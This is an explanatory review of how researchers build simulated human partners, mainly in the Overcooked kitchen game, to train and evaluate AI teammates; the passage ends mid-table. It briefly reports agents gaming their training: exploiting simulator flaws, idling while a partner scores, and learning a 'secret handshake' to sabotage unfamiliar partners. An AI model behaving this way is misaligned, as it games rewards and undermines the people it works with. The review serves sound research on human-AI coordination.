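# Simulated human partners for training and testing autonomous teammates

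## What a simulated human partner is and why researchers use one

A simulated human partner is a computer program that takes a person's place in a shared task. Researchers use these programs to train and test autonomous teammates, which are AI systems or robots meant to work with people, such as a household robot or software that runs a spacecraft's main engine while a person works the side thrusters. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review written with military operations in mind, counts people and AI systems as a team when they must coordinate to finish the task. Coordination is hard for the machine because it cannot observe much of what guides a person's actions. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) lists preferences, strategies and cognitive limits among these unobservable factors.

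Researchers can use the program in three ways. The teammate can practise with it during training, and researchers can pair it with a finished teammate to score the teammate's performance. It can also be built into the teammate as a model of the person, which the teammate uses to infer what the person intends and predict what they will do next. All three uses ultimately depend on whether success with the program predicts success with a person.

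### The Overcooked kitchen

Much of the evidence comes from one cooking game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. At every time step, each cook picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact", whose effect depends on the square the cook is facing. To make and deliver a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for it to cook, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns 20 points, which both cooks receive, so the game is a common-payoff task, meaning that all partners get the same reward. Carroll and colleagues scored a team by its reward over 400 time steps. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans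 without Human Data*, used tomatoes instead of onions and kept the 20-point reward.

Both groups used five kitchens, each with its own coordination problem.

| Layout | The kitchen | What the cooks have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One tight shared space | Who gets out of whose way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, one handy for filling pots, the other for serving | Who cooks and who delivers |
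| Coordination Ring | A loop that both cooks walk | Clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Forced Coordination | Supplies in one room, pots and serving area in the other | What to pass across, and when |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a counter | Carry ingredients round, or hand them over the counter |

Two competent cooks can still fail as a team in the Coordination Ring kitchen. They do well if both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but if they walk in opposite directions they block each other, even though neither has made a mistake.

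### Three levels of intent

In this literature, intent means whatever guides a person's actions and is hidden from the teammate. It has three levels. The final goal is the result the person wants, such as soup or a salad. A preference is about how to reach that goal, such as always using the left-hand pot when two are free. The next subtask is what the person is about to do, such as fetching a plate or an onion.

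Carroll and colleagues give an example of how two cooks can fail to divide subtasks. The human cook stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI cook faces a pot that still lacks an onion. Given the kitchen's layout, the best plan is for the human to turn round and add the onion while the AI plates and serves the soup. But the human's movements suggest that they are going for a plate. An AI cook that assumes its partner will follow the best plan will keep heading for its own plates, and neither cook will add the onion.

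*Overcooked* fixes the final goal in advance, since both cooks know that they are making soup. A high score is therefore evidence about how an agent handles preferences and subtasks, but not about whether it can infer the final goal. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and does not produce agents that infer human preferences in general. Household robots do have to infer the final goal. In *PACT* (2026), a study of a robot that must decide when to ask and when to act, the simulated residents have intentions that change from hour to hour and depend on what they did on earlier days.

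### Policies, best responses and self-play

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. J(π, σ) is the average total reward when a teammate with policy π works with a partner whose policy is σ. The best response to σ is the π that maximizes J(π, σ); for a set of partners, it is the π with the highest J averaged over the set.

Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself as partners, so it raises J(π, π), the agent's score with itself, which doesn't measure how well it works with anyone else. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates the problem using the example of robots that must avoid a collision. Some training runs settle on swerving left and others on swerving right. The robots never crash with their own copies, but robots from separate runs crash half the time. Self-play can also produce much stranger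 conventions. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human player would guess.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, posed the alternative problem of building agents that can work with a partner they have never met, which is called zero-shot coordination. In the strict version, which *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) spells out, agents train separately under a learning rule agreed on beforehand and then meet in cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. Other researchers, such as Strouse and colleagues, use the term for any first meeting, including one with a person. A person has not agreed to a learning rule, so success under the strict version does not by itself show that an agent can coordinate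 with people.

### Why cooperation needs a model of the person

Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games without playing a human during training. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why the same method would fail in a cooperative kitchen task. In both trees, the AI moves first, choosing left or right, and then the human moves.

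In the competitive tree, the human tries to keep the AI's reward low, so the AI judges each branch by its worst outcome. The worst outcome on the right is 3, which a competent opponent would force by going left. The worst outcome on the left is lower, so the AI goes right. The human then goes right by mistake, and the AI gets 7.

In the common-payoff tree, both players want a high reward, so the AI values each branch by the highest reward that can follow. It goes left, where a competent partner would get them both 8. But the human mistakenly goes left too, and both players get 1, the lowest reward in the tree.

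In general, an AI facing an opponent chooses the move that maximizes its reward, assuming the opponent will reply with the move that minimizes it. If the opponent makes a mistake, the AI still gets at least the reward it calculated. When the AI works with a partner it assumes is perfect, it expects the partner to maximize the reward too. The reward it calculates is then the most the team can get, so a mistake by the partner can only lower the reward or leave it unchanged.

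To do better, the AI has to account for how likely the slip is. If the human goes the wrong way with probability p, the left branch is worth 8(1 − p) + 1p, or 8 − 7p. If the right branch offered a guaranteed 5, for example, left would be the better choice only when p was below 3/7, about 43 per cent. Because p depends on the person and not on the rules of the game, it has to come from a model of the person.

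The guaranteed minimum result holds only for two players with exactly opposed interests, and even then a player who knows the opponent's weaknesses can often win by more. A mixed team's success is also not always evidence of coordination. Teams of people and AI agents have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that the agents' individual skill may explain these results. Justus and Baber add that such success often comes only after the humans have adapted to the machines.

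### What an error does in each job

No simulated person is exact, and the effect of an inaccuracy depends on what the simulated person is used for. Carroll and colleagues used simulated people in all three ways. They recorded pairs of people playing in each kitchen, split the recordings into two halves and fitted a model to each half by behavioural cloning, a kind of supervised learning that predicts what the recorded people did in each situation. One model served as a training partner and as the model inside a planning agent. The other, the human proxy, stood in for people in the tests.

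Errors in a training partner shape the teammate's habits. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the cloned partner was a very poor model of human play. Carroll and colleagues attribute the weaker results there to this, because the agents trained with it had adapted to behaviour that didn't match that of real people. Training can still tolerate some inaccuracy. The cloned model predicted real people much less well than it predicted the proxy, but agents trained with it still collaborated better than agents trained through self-play. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training partners need not be individually accurate if together they cover the range of human behaviour.

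In testing, the teammate is already finished, so an error in the simulated partner changes only what researchers believe about the teammate, making their judgment too favorable or too harsh. Real people learn an agent's quirks during a game and work around them, which the human proxy cannot do. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is why self-play agents, whose habits are the oddest, trailed by less with people than with the proxy. If they are right, testing with the proxy underrated those agents. Using the same simulated person for training and testing is also risky, because it rewards a teammate for having learned that program's peculiarities. Splitting the recordings between two models only partly prevents this, since models fitted in the same way to similar players will share blind spots. For example, neither of Carroll and colleagues' models could adapt.

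An error in the teammate's internal model of its partner affects its decisions during the task itself. Carroll and colleagues' planning agent searched for the best sequence of moves given its model of the partner. It did well with an exact model of the proxy. With the model from the other half of the recordings, the two cooks often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. This happened partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from both players to keep the search manageable, so no chance variation could break the loops. But the two models came from the same pool of players, and a real person would probably have differed more from the planner's model than the proxy did.

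Li, Ni and colleagues describe the usual assumptions behind such an internal model in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*. Many designs infer the person's goal by assuming that the person follows a fixed policy, chooses better actions more often but with some random error (noisy rationality), and understands perfectly how the task works. A design with a single model treats every departure from that model as noise, while one with several human types tries to identify which type the person is. If the person fits none of the assumptions, the teammate in either design can infer the wrong goal and help with that instead.

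### Why researchers simulate people

Researchers usually use simulated human partners to save money. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) begin from the expense of live human feedback and large behavioural datasets. Testing with people can be fairly inexpensive. Strouse and colleagues paid 114 participants an average of $10.74 each for a session of about 31 minutes, or about $1,200 in total. Even so, they first tested their agents with held-out artificial partners, as a "cheap proxy", to decide which agents to include in a human study. For this use, the simulated partners must rank the agents in the same order as people would, but they need not predict the actual scores.

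The number of episodes needed for training is a much stronger reason. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion time steps. People in their study played 300 steps a minute, so one person would have to play nonstop for more than six years to partner a single agent through its training. At the study's rates of pay, with 6,000 steps of partnered play per session, the wages would come to about $1.8 million. Carroll and colleagues used 5 to 11 million steps per agent for one of their training methods, but they had recorded only about 18,000 steps of human play per kitchen. Long training also requires a more accurate simulation, because a learning algorithm with millions of attempts will find whatever the program does that people would not and, as Carroll and colleagues warn, exploit it. Random errors average out over that many games, but the agent's strategy comes to depend on systematic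 ones.

Some tasks are too dangerous to practise with people. The National Academies observe that realistic training is often impossible for the most complex and changeable tasks, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, is funding simulated teammates for such settings in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*. Using a simulation for this reason assumes that it accurately represents how people behave under stress in rare emergencies. Its accuracy matters most in those situations, but is also hardest to check there because recordings of them are scarcest.

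A program can also play the same game again on demand. Simmons and colleagues ran 96,000 test episodes of a spacecraft-landing task from fixed starting conditions, so that every agent met the same partners in the same situations; their planned study with people has 100 participants. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar case for simulated teams, which let researchers change how a team is organised while keeping the tasks and the collaborators' profiles the same. Repetition reduces statistical error, but researchers who rely on it assume that whatever the program holds constant is unimportant in people, who get better, get bored and change their approach between games. Simmons and colleagues say they will not have tested whether their cross-play results carry over to human teams until their study with people is done.

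Finally, the researcher sets the simulated person's goal. A real participant's intent is hidden from both the experimenter and the teammate, and asking about it mid-task may change it. With a program, the researcher knows the true goal and can check whether and how soon the teammate inferred it correctly. *PACT* uses ten simulated residents in this way, each with a set personality profile. The check is informative only if the program's actions reveal its goal about as clearly as a person's would. A simulated cook that walks straight to the plates whenever it needs a plate makes its goal easy to infer, but people hesitate, double back and pick up the wrong thing. *PACT* also compares the simulated intentions with the daily intentions of real people, which bears on whether the goals are realistic, but not on how clearly people's actions reveal them.

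## Partners learned from human play or produced by training

Researchers can build a simulated partner by recording people and fitting a program to their behavior. They can also train partners without human data using reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error on a reward. A partner fitted to recordings resembles people only where the recordings cover their behavior. Trained partners can be as numerous and varied as the computing budget allows, but nothing in their training makes them act like people, so their designers have to guess how people differ from one another.

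### Cloning recorded play

Carroll and colleagues recorded online workers playing in pairs through a web page, for about 1,200 time steps a game. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair earned less than roughly what one person could have earned alone. This left 12 to 17 joint games per kitchen, with the fewest in Forced Coordination and the most in Asymmetric Advantages. Because of this filter, the clones imitate pairs who managed to work together, and the data leave out pairs who got in each other's way and who might need a good teammate most.

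The researchers divided each kitchen's games at random between the training partner and the human proxy, then split each joint game into two single-player records. Each record lists every situation the player was in and the action they took there. Each model was fitted to six to nine joint games, less the 15 per cent held back to check the fit.

So few games cover only a fraction of a kitchen's possible arrangements. To help the clone generalize, Carroll and colleagues designed a 64-number summary of the situation by hand. It gives the positions, relative to the player, of the other cook, the nearest onion, dish and soup, the dispensers, the serving area, and the nearest pot in each state from empty to ready. It also records where the player is, which way they are facing and whether they are next to an empty counter. A small neural network turns these numbers into a probability for each of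 the six actions.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a single time step this loss is −log π(a|s), where a is the action the person took in situation s. The loss is 0.69 if the network gave that action a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the recordings, so the clone averages over players who behave differently. If half the players always turn left at a certain spot and the other half always turn right, the best-fitting clone turns left half the time. Because it has no memory of earlier steps, it chooses at random again each time it returns to that spot, and so plays like neither group. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found signs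 that Carroll and colleagues' clones varied less than people do. They measured one player's share of the onions put in pots and of the soups delivered in each game, and the clones' games covered only part of the range that people's games covered.

The clones also got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action once it has been stuck in one position for three or more time steps. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect on the clones' behaviour. Taken literally, though, it would also interrupt a cook waiting by a pot for the soup.

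The researchers fitted five versions of each model from different random starting points, then picked one training partner and one human proxy by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher. They reasoned that a clone usually plays a little worse than the people it copies, and that the gap between the two models should reflect this. The precaution is sensible, but it affects how far the proxy can be trusted, because the researchers partly chose the difference between the training partner and the "human" in the test.

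Newer clones are designed to preserve the differences between kinds of player. In Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, first describes the different behaviours in the recordings. A second network learns to generate a compressed version of these descriptions from the last few moments of play. The network that chooses actions receives the current situation and this compressed description, which the program renews after a fixed number of steps. Two clones in the same situation can therefore follow different plans for a while.

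A researcher can also request a particular style of partner by typing in the opening description, which makes the clone useful as a stand-in for people in safety tests. Trivedi and colleagues borrow the term "inner speech" from psychology but don't claim that the program reproduces what happens in a brain. A model wrote the descriptions from the players' behaviour, without the players' own accounts of it, so the clone can't distinguish between players who did the same thing for different reasons.

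### Training a teammate beside a clone

To a teammate in training, a partner whose policy never changes is simply part of the kitchen. At each step the teammate picks an action a, the clone draws an action b with probability π_H(b|s), and the game moves to a new situation s′. Averaging over what the clone might do gives the chance of each new situation:

T_H(s′|s, a) = Σ_b π_H(b|s) · T(s′|s, a, b)

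Here T stands for the rules of the two-player game and T_H for those of the one-player game with the clone built in. Carroll and colleagues trained the teammate on this one-player game with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Early in training they added small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduced them to zero.

When the teammate trained with a competent clone from the start, it often let the clone earn the reward alone and never learned to cook well. Carroll and colleagues therefore started with self-play and phased in the clone. In Cramped Room, training was pure self-play for the first 500,000 steps, and by 3 million steps the clone was the only partner. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score without the other, so an idle teammate earns nothing.

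The finished teammate is a best response to one clone, and it inherits two of that clone's limits. The first is that the recordings show people playing with people, so a clone paired with an agent can reach situations that no recording covers. Its actions there are guesses, which a learning algorithm may exploit. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically having people play with the current agent, adding those games to the data and refitting the clone. That would correct the guesses, but it would require people to take part during training. The second limit is that the clone cannot adapt, which more games of this kind would not change. The teammate therefore has no chance to learn that a real partner will work out its habits after a few soups.

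### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues replaced the recordings with a large cast of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights.
2. Save three copies of each agent: one before it has learned anything, one when it reaches half of its final reward, and one at the end of training. This gives 96 partners.
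3. Freeze the partners, so that they stop learning.
4. Train one new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96, changing partners from episode to episode.

The new agent is thus trained as a best response to all 96 at once.

The seeds represent different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet head-on, because separate self-play runs can settle on different ones. The runs have to be separate because agents that train together for a shared reward come to play alike. The three saved stages represent different skill levels, and they require no extra training because every agent passes through them anyway.

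Because the partners are frozen, only the new agent adjusts. It isn't told which partner it has been paired with, but its network has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. If it has seen its partner go clockwise twice, for example, it can learn to go clockwise too. The agent therefore learns a single policy for both recognizing partners and adapting to them.

It is less clear that the stages resemble human learners. An untrained network acts roughly at random, and a half-trained one may have learned to fill pots but not to use plates. A person playing for the first time knows from everyday life that soup needs a plate but fumbles with the keys, and so needs different help from the half-trained network, even though both score badly. The earlier stages do seem to matter to the method. Strouse and colleagues found that the teammate did much worse without them, and that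 varying the partners' network design as well brought no improvement.

### Partners with hidden preferences

All 96 partners in Fictitious Co-Play learned from the same reward, which the game gives for soup. Yu and colleagues built a kitchen layout, Distant Tomato, in which this becomes a serious weakness. Three onions make one kind of soup there, and three tomatoes make another. Both soups earn 20 points, but a pot with both ingredients earns nothing. Although tomato soup cooks faster, the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better plan.

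When Yu and colleagues ran Fictitious Co-Play in this kitchen, every partner in the pool learned to cook only onion soup, so the teammate trained with that pool never worked with a partner that used tomatoes. If a person who dislikes onions starts filling a pot with tomatoes, this teammate adds an onion and ruins the soup. More seeds wouldn't help, because each new self-play agent would also learn that onions earn more reward.

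Yu and colleagues call their remedy Hidden-Utility Self-Play. They train agents in pairs, in which one agent maximizes the ordinary game reward and the other maximizes a hidden reward of its own. The two train together until, ideally, neither could do better by changing its policy alone. Only the agent with the hidden reward then joins the pool of simulated partners.

The hidden reward is a weighted sum of game events:

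R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂)

The vector φ records which events happen at that step, and w sets how much each is worth to the partner. In Distant Tomato, for instance, placing an onion and placing a tomato in a pot can each be worth −10, 0 or 10. A partner with −10 for onions and 10 for tomatoes will fill pots with tomatoes even though the game gives a higher reward for onion soup.

To build the pool, Yu and colleagues drew 36 sets of weights at random and trained a partner on each. Many of the partners were near-duplicates, because different weights can lead to the same behaviour. The team therefore counted how often each partner triggered each event and selected 18 partners one at a time, always adding the one whose counts differed most from those already chosen. They then added 18 partners trained on the ordinary game reward. These were six agents, each taken at three stages of training,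 from Maximum Entropy Population-based training, a method that rewards a population for varied behaviour. The final teammate trains with all 36 partners and has a memory, so it can infer a partner's goals from its moves.

Yu and colleagues also prove that hidden rewards can represent any person who follows a fixed policy. The proof works backwards from the behaviour. It starts with the person's policy and a teammate that responds to it optimally, and then constructs a reward under which the person's own policy is optimal too. If a* is the person's most frequent action in situation s, each other action a gets a lower long-run value Q, according to

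Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*) = α · log[π(a|s) / π(a*|s)]

where α is a positive constant. With α = 1, an action that the person takes a tenth as often as the favourite is worth 2.3 less. (Noisy rationality links value and probability in the same way.) The proof uses a version of the game that gives some credit for randomness, so even erratic play counts as optimal for a suitable reward.

This theorem establishes that some reward can explain any fixed behaviour, so it is too general to show which rewards people are likely to have or whether a particular pool contains them. In Distant Tomato, Yu and colleagues drew 36 of the 34,992 possible combinations of the weights they allowed. Their choice of weights also involved assumptions. Picking up a tomato could be worth 0, 10 or 20 but not a negative amount, while spoiling a pot could be worth 10. The researchers acknowledge that someone who knows the task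 has to choose which events receive weights. That is fairly easy for a kitchen, but for a home it would mean listing in advance what residents might care about.

### Sampling from a space of play styles

A pool has a finite number of partners, and a real person's style may fall between theirs. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, which replaces the pool with a model that can generate new partners. GAMMA trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, on recorded games from people or from a pool of artificial partners playing one another. The encoder reads a whole game and compresses one player's style into a short list of numbers, z. The decoder takes z and the game so far and predicts that player's next action.

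Training maximizes

E[ Σ_t log p(a_t | z, history) ] − β · KL( q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I) )

The sum is the same as the clone's objective, except that the decoder also receives z, so it can predict different actions for left-turners and right-turners instead of averaging them. The KL term measures how much the encoder's output q differs from a standard normal distribution, and β sets the term's weight. This term keeps the styles close together around zero. Without it, the encoder could scatter the recorded players across the space, and a point between two of them might decode into incoherent behavior.

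To train a teammate, the researchers draw a new z from the bell-shaped distribution for each episode, and the decoder plays the partner in the style that z encodes. The teammate learns by reinforcement to score well on average over all the styles, without copying the recorded players' moves itself.

A small set of human games can guide which partners are sampled. Liang and colleagues fine-tune a model that they first trained on artificial partners, run the human games through the encoder and average the resulting z values. They then sample partners from a bell curve centred on that average instead of on zero. The artificial games provide most of the data, and 20 to 50 human games are enough to show which region people occupy. However, if people fall into two groups, such as onion cooks and tomato cooks, the average may lie between them, where nobody plays. The new distribution is as wide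 as the old one, so it will probably still reach both groups, but it will sample most densely between them.

The method assumes that a blend of two plausible partners is also plausible. Liang and colleagues support this with maps in which the generated partners cover much more of the style space than the original pool. The maps show variety, but because they come from the team's own encoder, they are weak evidence that any person would play like the generated partners.

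The model also can't produce a strategy that its source lacks altogether. Liang and colleagues found this problem with partners from CoMeDi, a method that builds a pool by looking for agents that score badly with one another while guarding against deliberate sabotage. In a kitchen with both ingredients, an onion cook and a tomato cook can leave a pot in a state that neither can fix. CoMeDi's safeguard discourages such pairs, and its pool contained no tomato cooks. The generative model trained on that pool never cooked tomatoes either.

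### Searching for difficult partners

With random sampling, much of the training time goes to partners that the teammate already handles well. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second learner, the adversary, which searches the style space for partners that the teammate still coordinates poorly with.

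The simplest adversary would look for the partner with whom the teammate scores lowest, which in a cooperative game is a saboteur. Earlier methods that trained partners to score badly with strangers had a subtler version of this problem. Some agents learned a secret handshake, a sequence of moves used to identify similar agents, and sabotaged the game whenever the other cook failed to complete it.

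Chaudhary and colleagues use two safeguards. They freeze the generative model, so the adversary can choose a style but can't change how a style plays. They also score each partner P by regret:

regret = J(P, P) − J(teammate, P)

Regret is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the teammate. Suppose one partner earns 200 points with its copy and 60 with the teammate. Its regret is 140, which means good cooperation was possible but the teammate did not achieve it. A saboteur that earns nothing with anyone has a regret of zero, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. As the teammate improves with one kind of partner, the regret for that kind falls and the adversary switches to another kind.

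A search for partners with high regret will also tend to pass over unskilled partners in favour of competent ones with unfamiliar habits. A beginner does poorly with another beginner and better with a skilled cook, so a beginner-like partner has low or even negative regret. Chaudhary and colleagues assume that a partner's score with its copy is close to the best that anyone could achieve with that partner. That assumption is least likely to hold for unskilled partners, and a teammate for the general public will meet many of them.

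### Varying the kitchen along with the partner

Every teammate described so far trained in the kitchen where it would later work. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) extend Fictitious Co-Play, aiming to train a teammate that can help a stranger in a kitchen it has never seen. First, they train self-play agents on a stream of computer-generated kitchens and save early, middle and late versions of each agent. Then they freeze these partners and train the teammate with them, again across many kitchens. They reserve the five classic layouts for testing.

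The agents still had different arbitrary conventions despite the changing kitchens, so a pool of partners was not redundant. Zhang and colleagues found this by placing the agents in identical situations. In one, a cook in Counter Circuit stands just below the right-hand pot, holding an onion and facing left. Some agents in the pool mostly moved left, and others mostly moved up or used the pot.

Varying both partners and layouts makes learning harder, since a surprising event may come from an unfamiliar partner or layout. An earlier attempt to combine the two with standard networks had not performed well. Zhang and colleagues also train the teammate to predict the next situation from the game so far and its own chosen action. Beyond these, only the layout and the partner's move determine the next situation, so a network that predicts it well must have picked up information about both. The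 teammate's objective is its average reward minus λ times the prediction error, where λ sets the weight of the prediction task. The method still doesn't address hidden preferences, because every partner in the pool learned from the ordinary soup reward, whichever layout it was in.

### Partners that adapt in return

People change how they play once they notice what their teammate does, but most of these simulated partners do not. Yu and colleagues restrict their proof to people who don't adapt, and Strouse and colleagues deliberately freeze their partners. Liang and colleagues' decoder takes the history of the game into account, so its partners can adapt within an episode, but only in the ways the players in its source games did. Games between self-play agents contain few examples of one player learning another's habits, because these agents have only had to work with themselves.

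When both sides learn at the same time, the pair develops private conventions, the same problem that arises in self-play. Carroll and colleagues proposed two alternatives, giving the clone a memory or explicitly modeling how people learn during a game. Either would need recordings of people getting used to an agent, but their clones were trained on games between people. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026) addresses the problem during training by pairing the teammate with partners that also adapt.

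Training with a partner that learns can teach the teammate to act predictably for a while so that the partner does some of the adapting. A fixed partner can't teach this, because the teammate's best strategy is always to work out the partner's habits and adapt to them. How much the teammate should rely on its partner adapting depends on how fast real people learn. If the simulated partner learned too quickly, the teammate would be trained to rely on this too much.

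### Matching the person to a library of agents

Ni, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming*, argue against learning a model of the person. In their view, learned models rest on assumptions that real people break: that a person acts optimally for some unknown reward, that people are all of one type, and that a person's policy stays the same over time. But a behavioural clone doesn't assume that people act optimally, and a generative model is built to represent many types. The assumption that a person's policy stays the same is much harder for any of these methods to avoid.

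Their test game is Team Space Fortress, in which two players fly spaceships against a rotating fortress. The bait flies close to draw the fortress's fire, which lowers its shield, and the shooter then attacks from behind. The researchers built a library of nine bait policies and seven shooter policies, some trained with different rewards and some written wholly or partly as rules. They had all 63 pairs play together in advance and stored the average number of fortresses each pair destroyed.

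During a game with a person, the agent compares the person's recent actions with what each library policy for that role would have done. The comparison is based on cross-entropy, the quantity that a clone's training minimizes. The agent finds the closest match, looks up in a stored table which policy works best with it, and switches to that policy. It repeats this throughout the game. Four entries from the table show why the match matters.

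| | Shooter S2, trained by reinforcement | Shooter S6, keeps opposite the bait by rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Bait B3, trained to turn, with a speed limit** | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| **Bait B9, trained to play defensively** | 5.7 | 2.1 |

If the person flies like B3, the agent should play S6. If the agent mistakes a defensive player for B3, it will also play S6. The predicted result in the table is then 2.1 fortresses, compared with 5.7 for S2.

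The library of nine types of bait and seven types of shooter serves in practice as a human model, although Ni and colleagues describe the approach as free of one. The designers also drew on human play. They rewarded the baits for behaviour inspired by experiments with human teams and based the rule-following shooters on a habit of successful human pairs. The method doesn't fit parameters to recordings, but it still assumes that each person plays enough like some policy in the library for the comparison to be informative. The closest of nine policies may be a poor match, and choosing it doesn't by itself show how poor.

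Using the table also assumes that the best partner for the look-alike is the best partner for the person. The pairs of agents destroyed 6.03 fortresses on average, against 2.60 for pairs of people in an earlier study. A person may share B3's general style but fly far less precisely, and the shooter that performs best with B3 could depend on that precision. The agent's switches can also affect its later comparisons, because the person may respond to a new policy by playing differently. The next comparison will then measure that reaction as well as the person's own style.

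## Partners built from theories of behaviour or played by language models

A designer can derive a simulated partner from a theory of behaviour, such as a formula for how often people choose badly or laboratory measurements of how slowly they react. Recordings of what people did don't explain why they make mistakes, and neither does self-play, which shows what earns reward. A more recent approach gives the person's part to a language model, a program that learned to write from large amounts of text. Both approaches can supply a partner for a task that nobody has recorded yet, but the partner makes only the mistakes that its theory or language model can produce.

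### Noisy rationality

The best-known theory of this kind is noisy rationality, which turns the value of each action into a probability:

P(a|s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

Q(s, a), the value of action a in situation s, is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action. The sum runs over all the available actions b, so the probabilities add up to 1. β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β rises, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

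The formula can give p, the probability that the human slips in Carroll and colleagues' cooperative game tree. On the left branch, the human chooses between rewards of 8 and 1, a difference of 7, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(7β)).

| β | Chance of choosing the 8 | Chance of choosing the 1 | Average reward on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 4.74 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 7.99 |

If going right guaranteed a reward of 5, the AI should go right with a partner whose β is 0.02 and left with a partner whose β is 1. The meaning of a β value depends on the units of reward, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. A β fitted in one game therefore can't be reused without adjustment in another with a different scoring system.

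Much of the formula's appeal is that it has only one number to fit, which is far easier than fitting a neural network. The values of the actions are harder to obtain. In a shared kitchen, the value of fetching a plate depends on whether the other cook is about to finish the soup, so the designer has to assume how both cooks will act from then on before the formula can predict anything.

The more reward a mistake loses, the less often a noisily rational partner makes it. That is plausible for a cook choosing between two pots at nearly the same distance. It doesn't fit a beginner who does most things well but doesn't know that soup must be served in a dish. Setting the rationality parameter β high makes this mistake almost impossible, while setting it low also adds mistakes to the tasks the beginner does well.

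### Errors that repeat

The formula also treats each error as independent of the ones before it. Suppose that clockwise is the better direction in the Coordination Ring kitchen, and that a noisily rational cook turns the wrong way 10 per cent of the time. The chance of ten wrong turns in a row is one in ten billion, yet a person who is used to walking anticlockwise will make them in every game. Even after nine wrong turns, the formula gives a tenth a probability of 10 per cent. A teammate that re-estimates β during play does little better, because its new estimate will describe this person as acting almost at random, even though they always turn the same way.

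Laidlaw and Dragan's answer, in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), is to apply the formula to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Here J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each person is a single draw from this distribution and keeps the same policy throughout the game, so an error in that policy recurs whenever the same situation does. Simmons and colleagues describe the result as a distribution over plausible policies to which a teammate can learn a best response.

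Suppose, for example, that people have only two habits, walking clockwise and walking anticlockwise, and that everyone mistakenly walks the other way on 5 per cent of turns. With the same teammate, the clockwise habit earns 200 points and the anticlockwise habit 180. At β = 0.1, the clockwise habit is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely, so the starting probabilities are 88 per cent for clockwise and 12 per cent for anticlockwise. If the person walks anticlockwise on the first turn, the probability that they have the anticlockwise habit rises to 72 per cent. After a second turn in that direction, it is 98 per cent, and the teammate can change direction.

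There are far too many real policies to list like this, so a program can only approximate the distribution. The distribution also ranks policies by reward alone. A cook who spins round once before picking up each onion loses about as much time as one who hesitates, so the two get about the same probability, though only the cook who hesitates resembles a person. The distribution can represent almost any stable bad habit, but it doesn't reflect which habits people actually have.

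### Partners with human reaction times and eyesight

Some of that information comes from physiology. Simmons and colleagues build "cognitively constrained" partners, which learn to play a game as well as human delays and perceptual limits allow. The test task is a version of Lunar Lander, a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags.

In this version, one partner switches the main engine on or off while the other fires the left side thruster, the right one or neither, so neither can land the craft alone. Simmons and colleagues fixed this division because looser arrangements tend to leave one partner in charge. An AI that may correct a person's input becomes a backup that catches mistakes, and people who can renegotiate the division of work often take back large parts of it.

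Both partners receive the same reward. It rises as the craft nears the pad, slows down and becomes more upright, and falls slightly with each frame of thrust. A crash subtracts 100 points and a landing adds up to 100. The standard game gives the same reward for landing anywhere on the terrain, but people naturally aim between the flags, so Simmons and colleagues added a penalty that starts at 25 points just outside the landing zone and reaches 100 at the edge of the screen.

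A layer of software between the game and the constrained partner imposes three delays.

| Delay | Average, depending on the partner | Effect |
|---|---|---|
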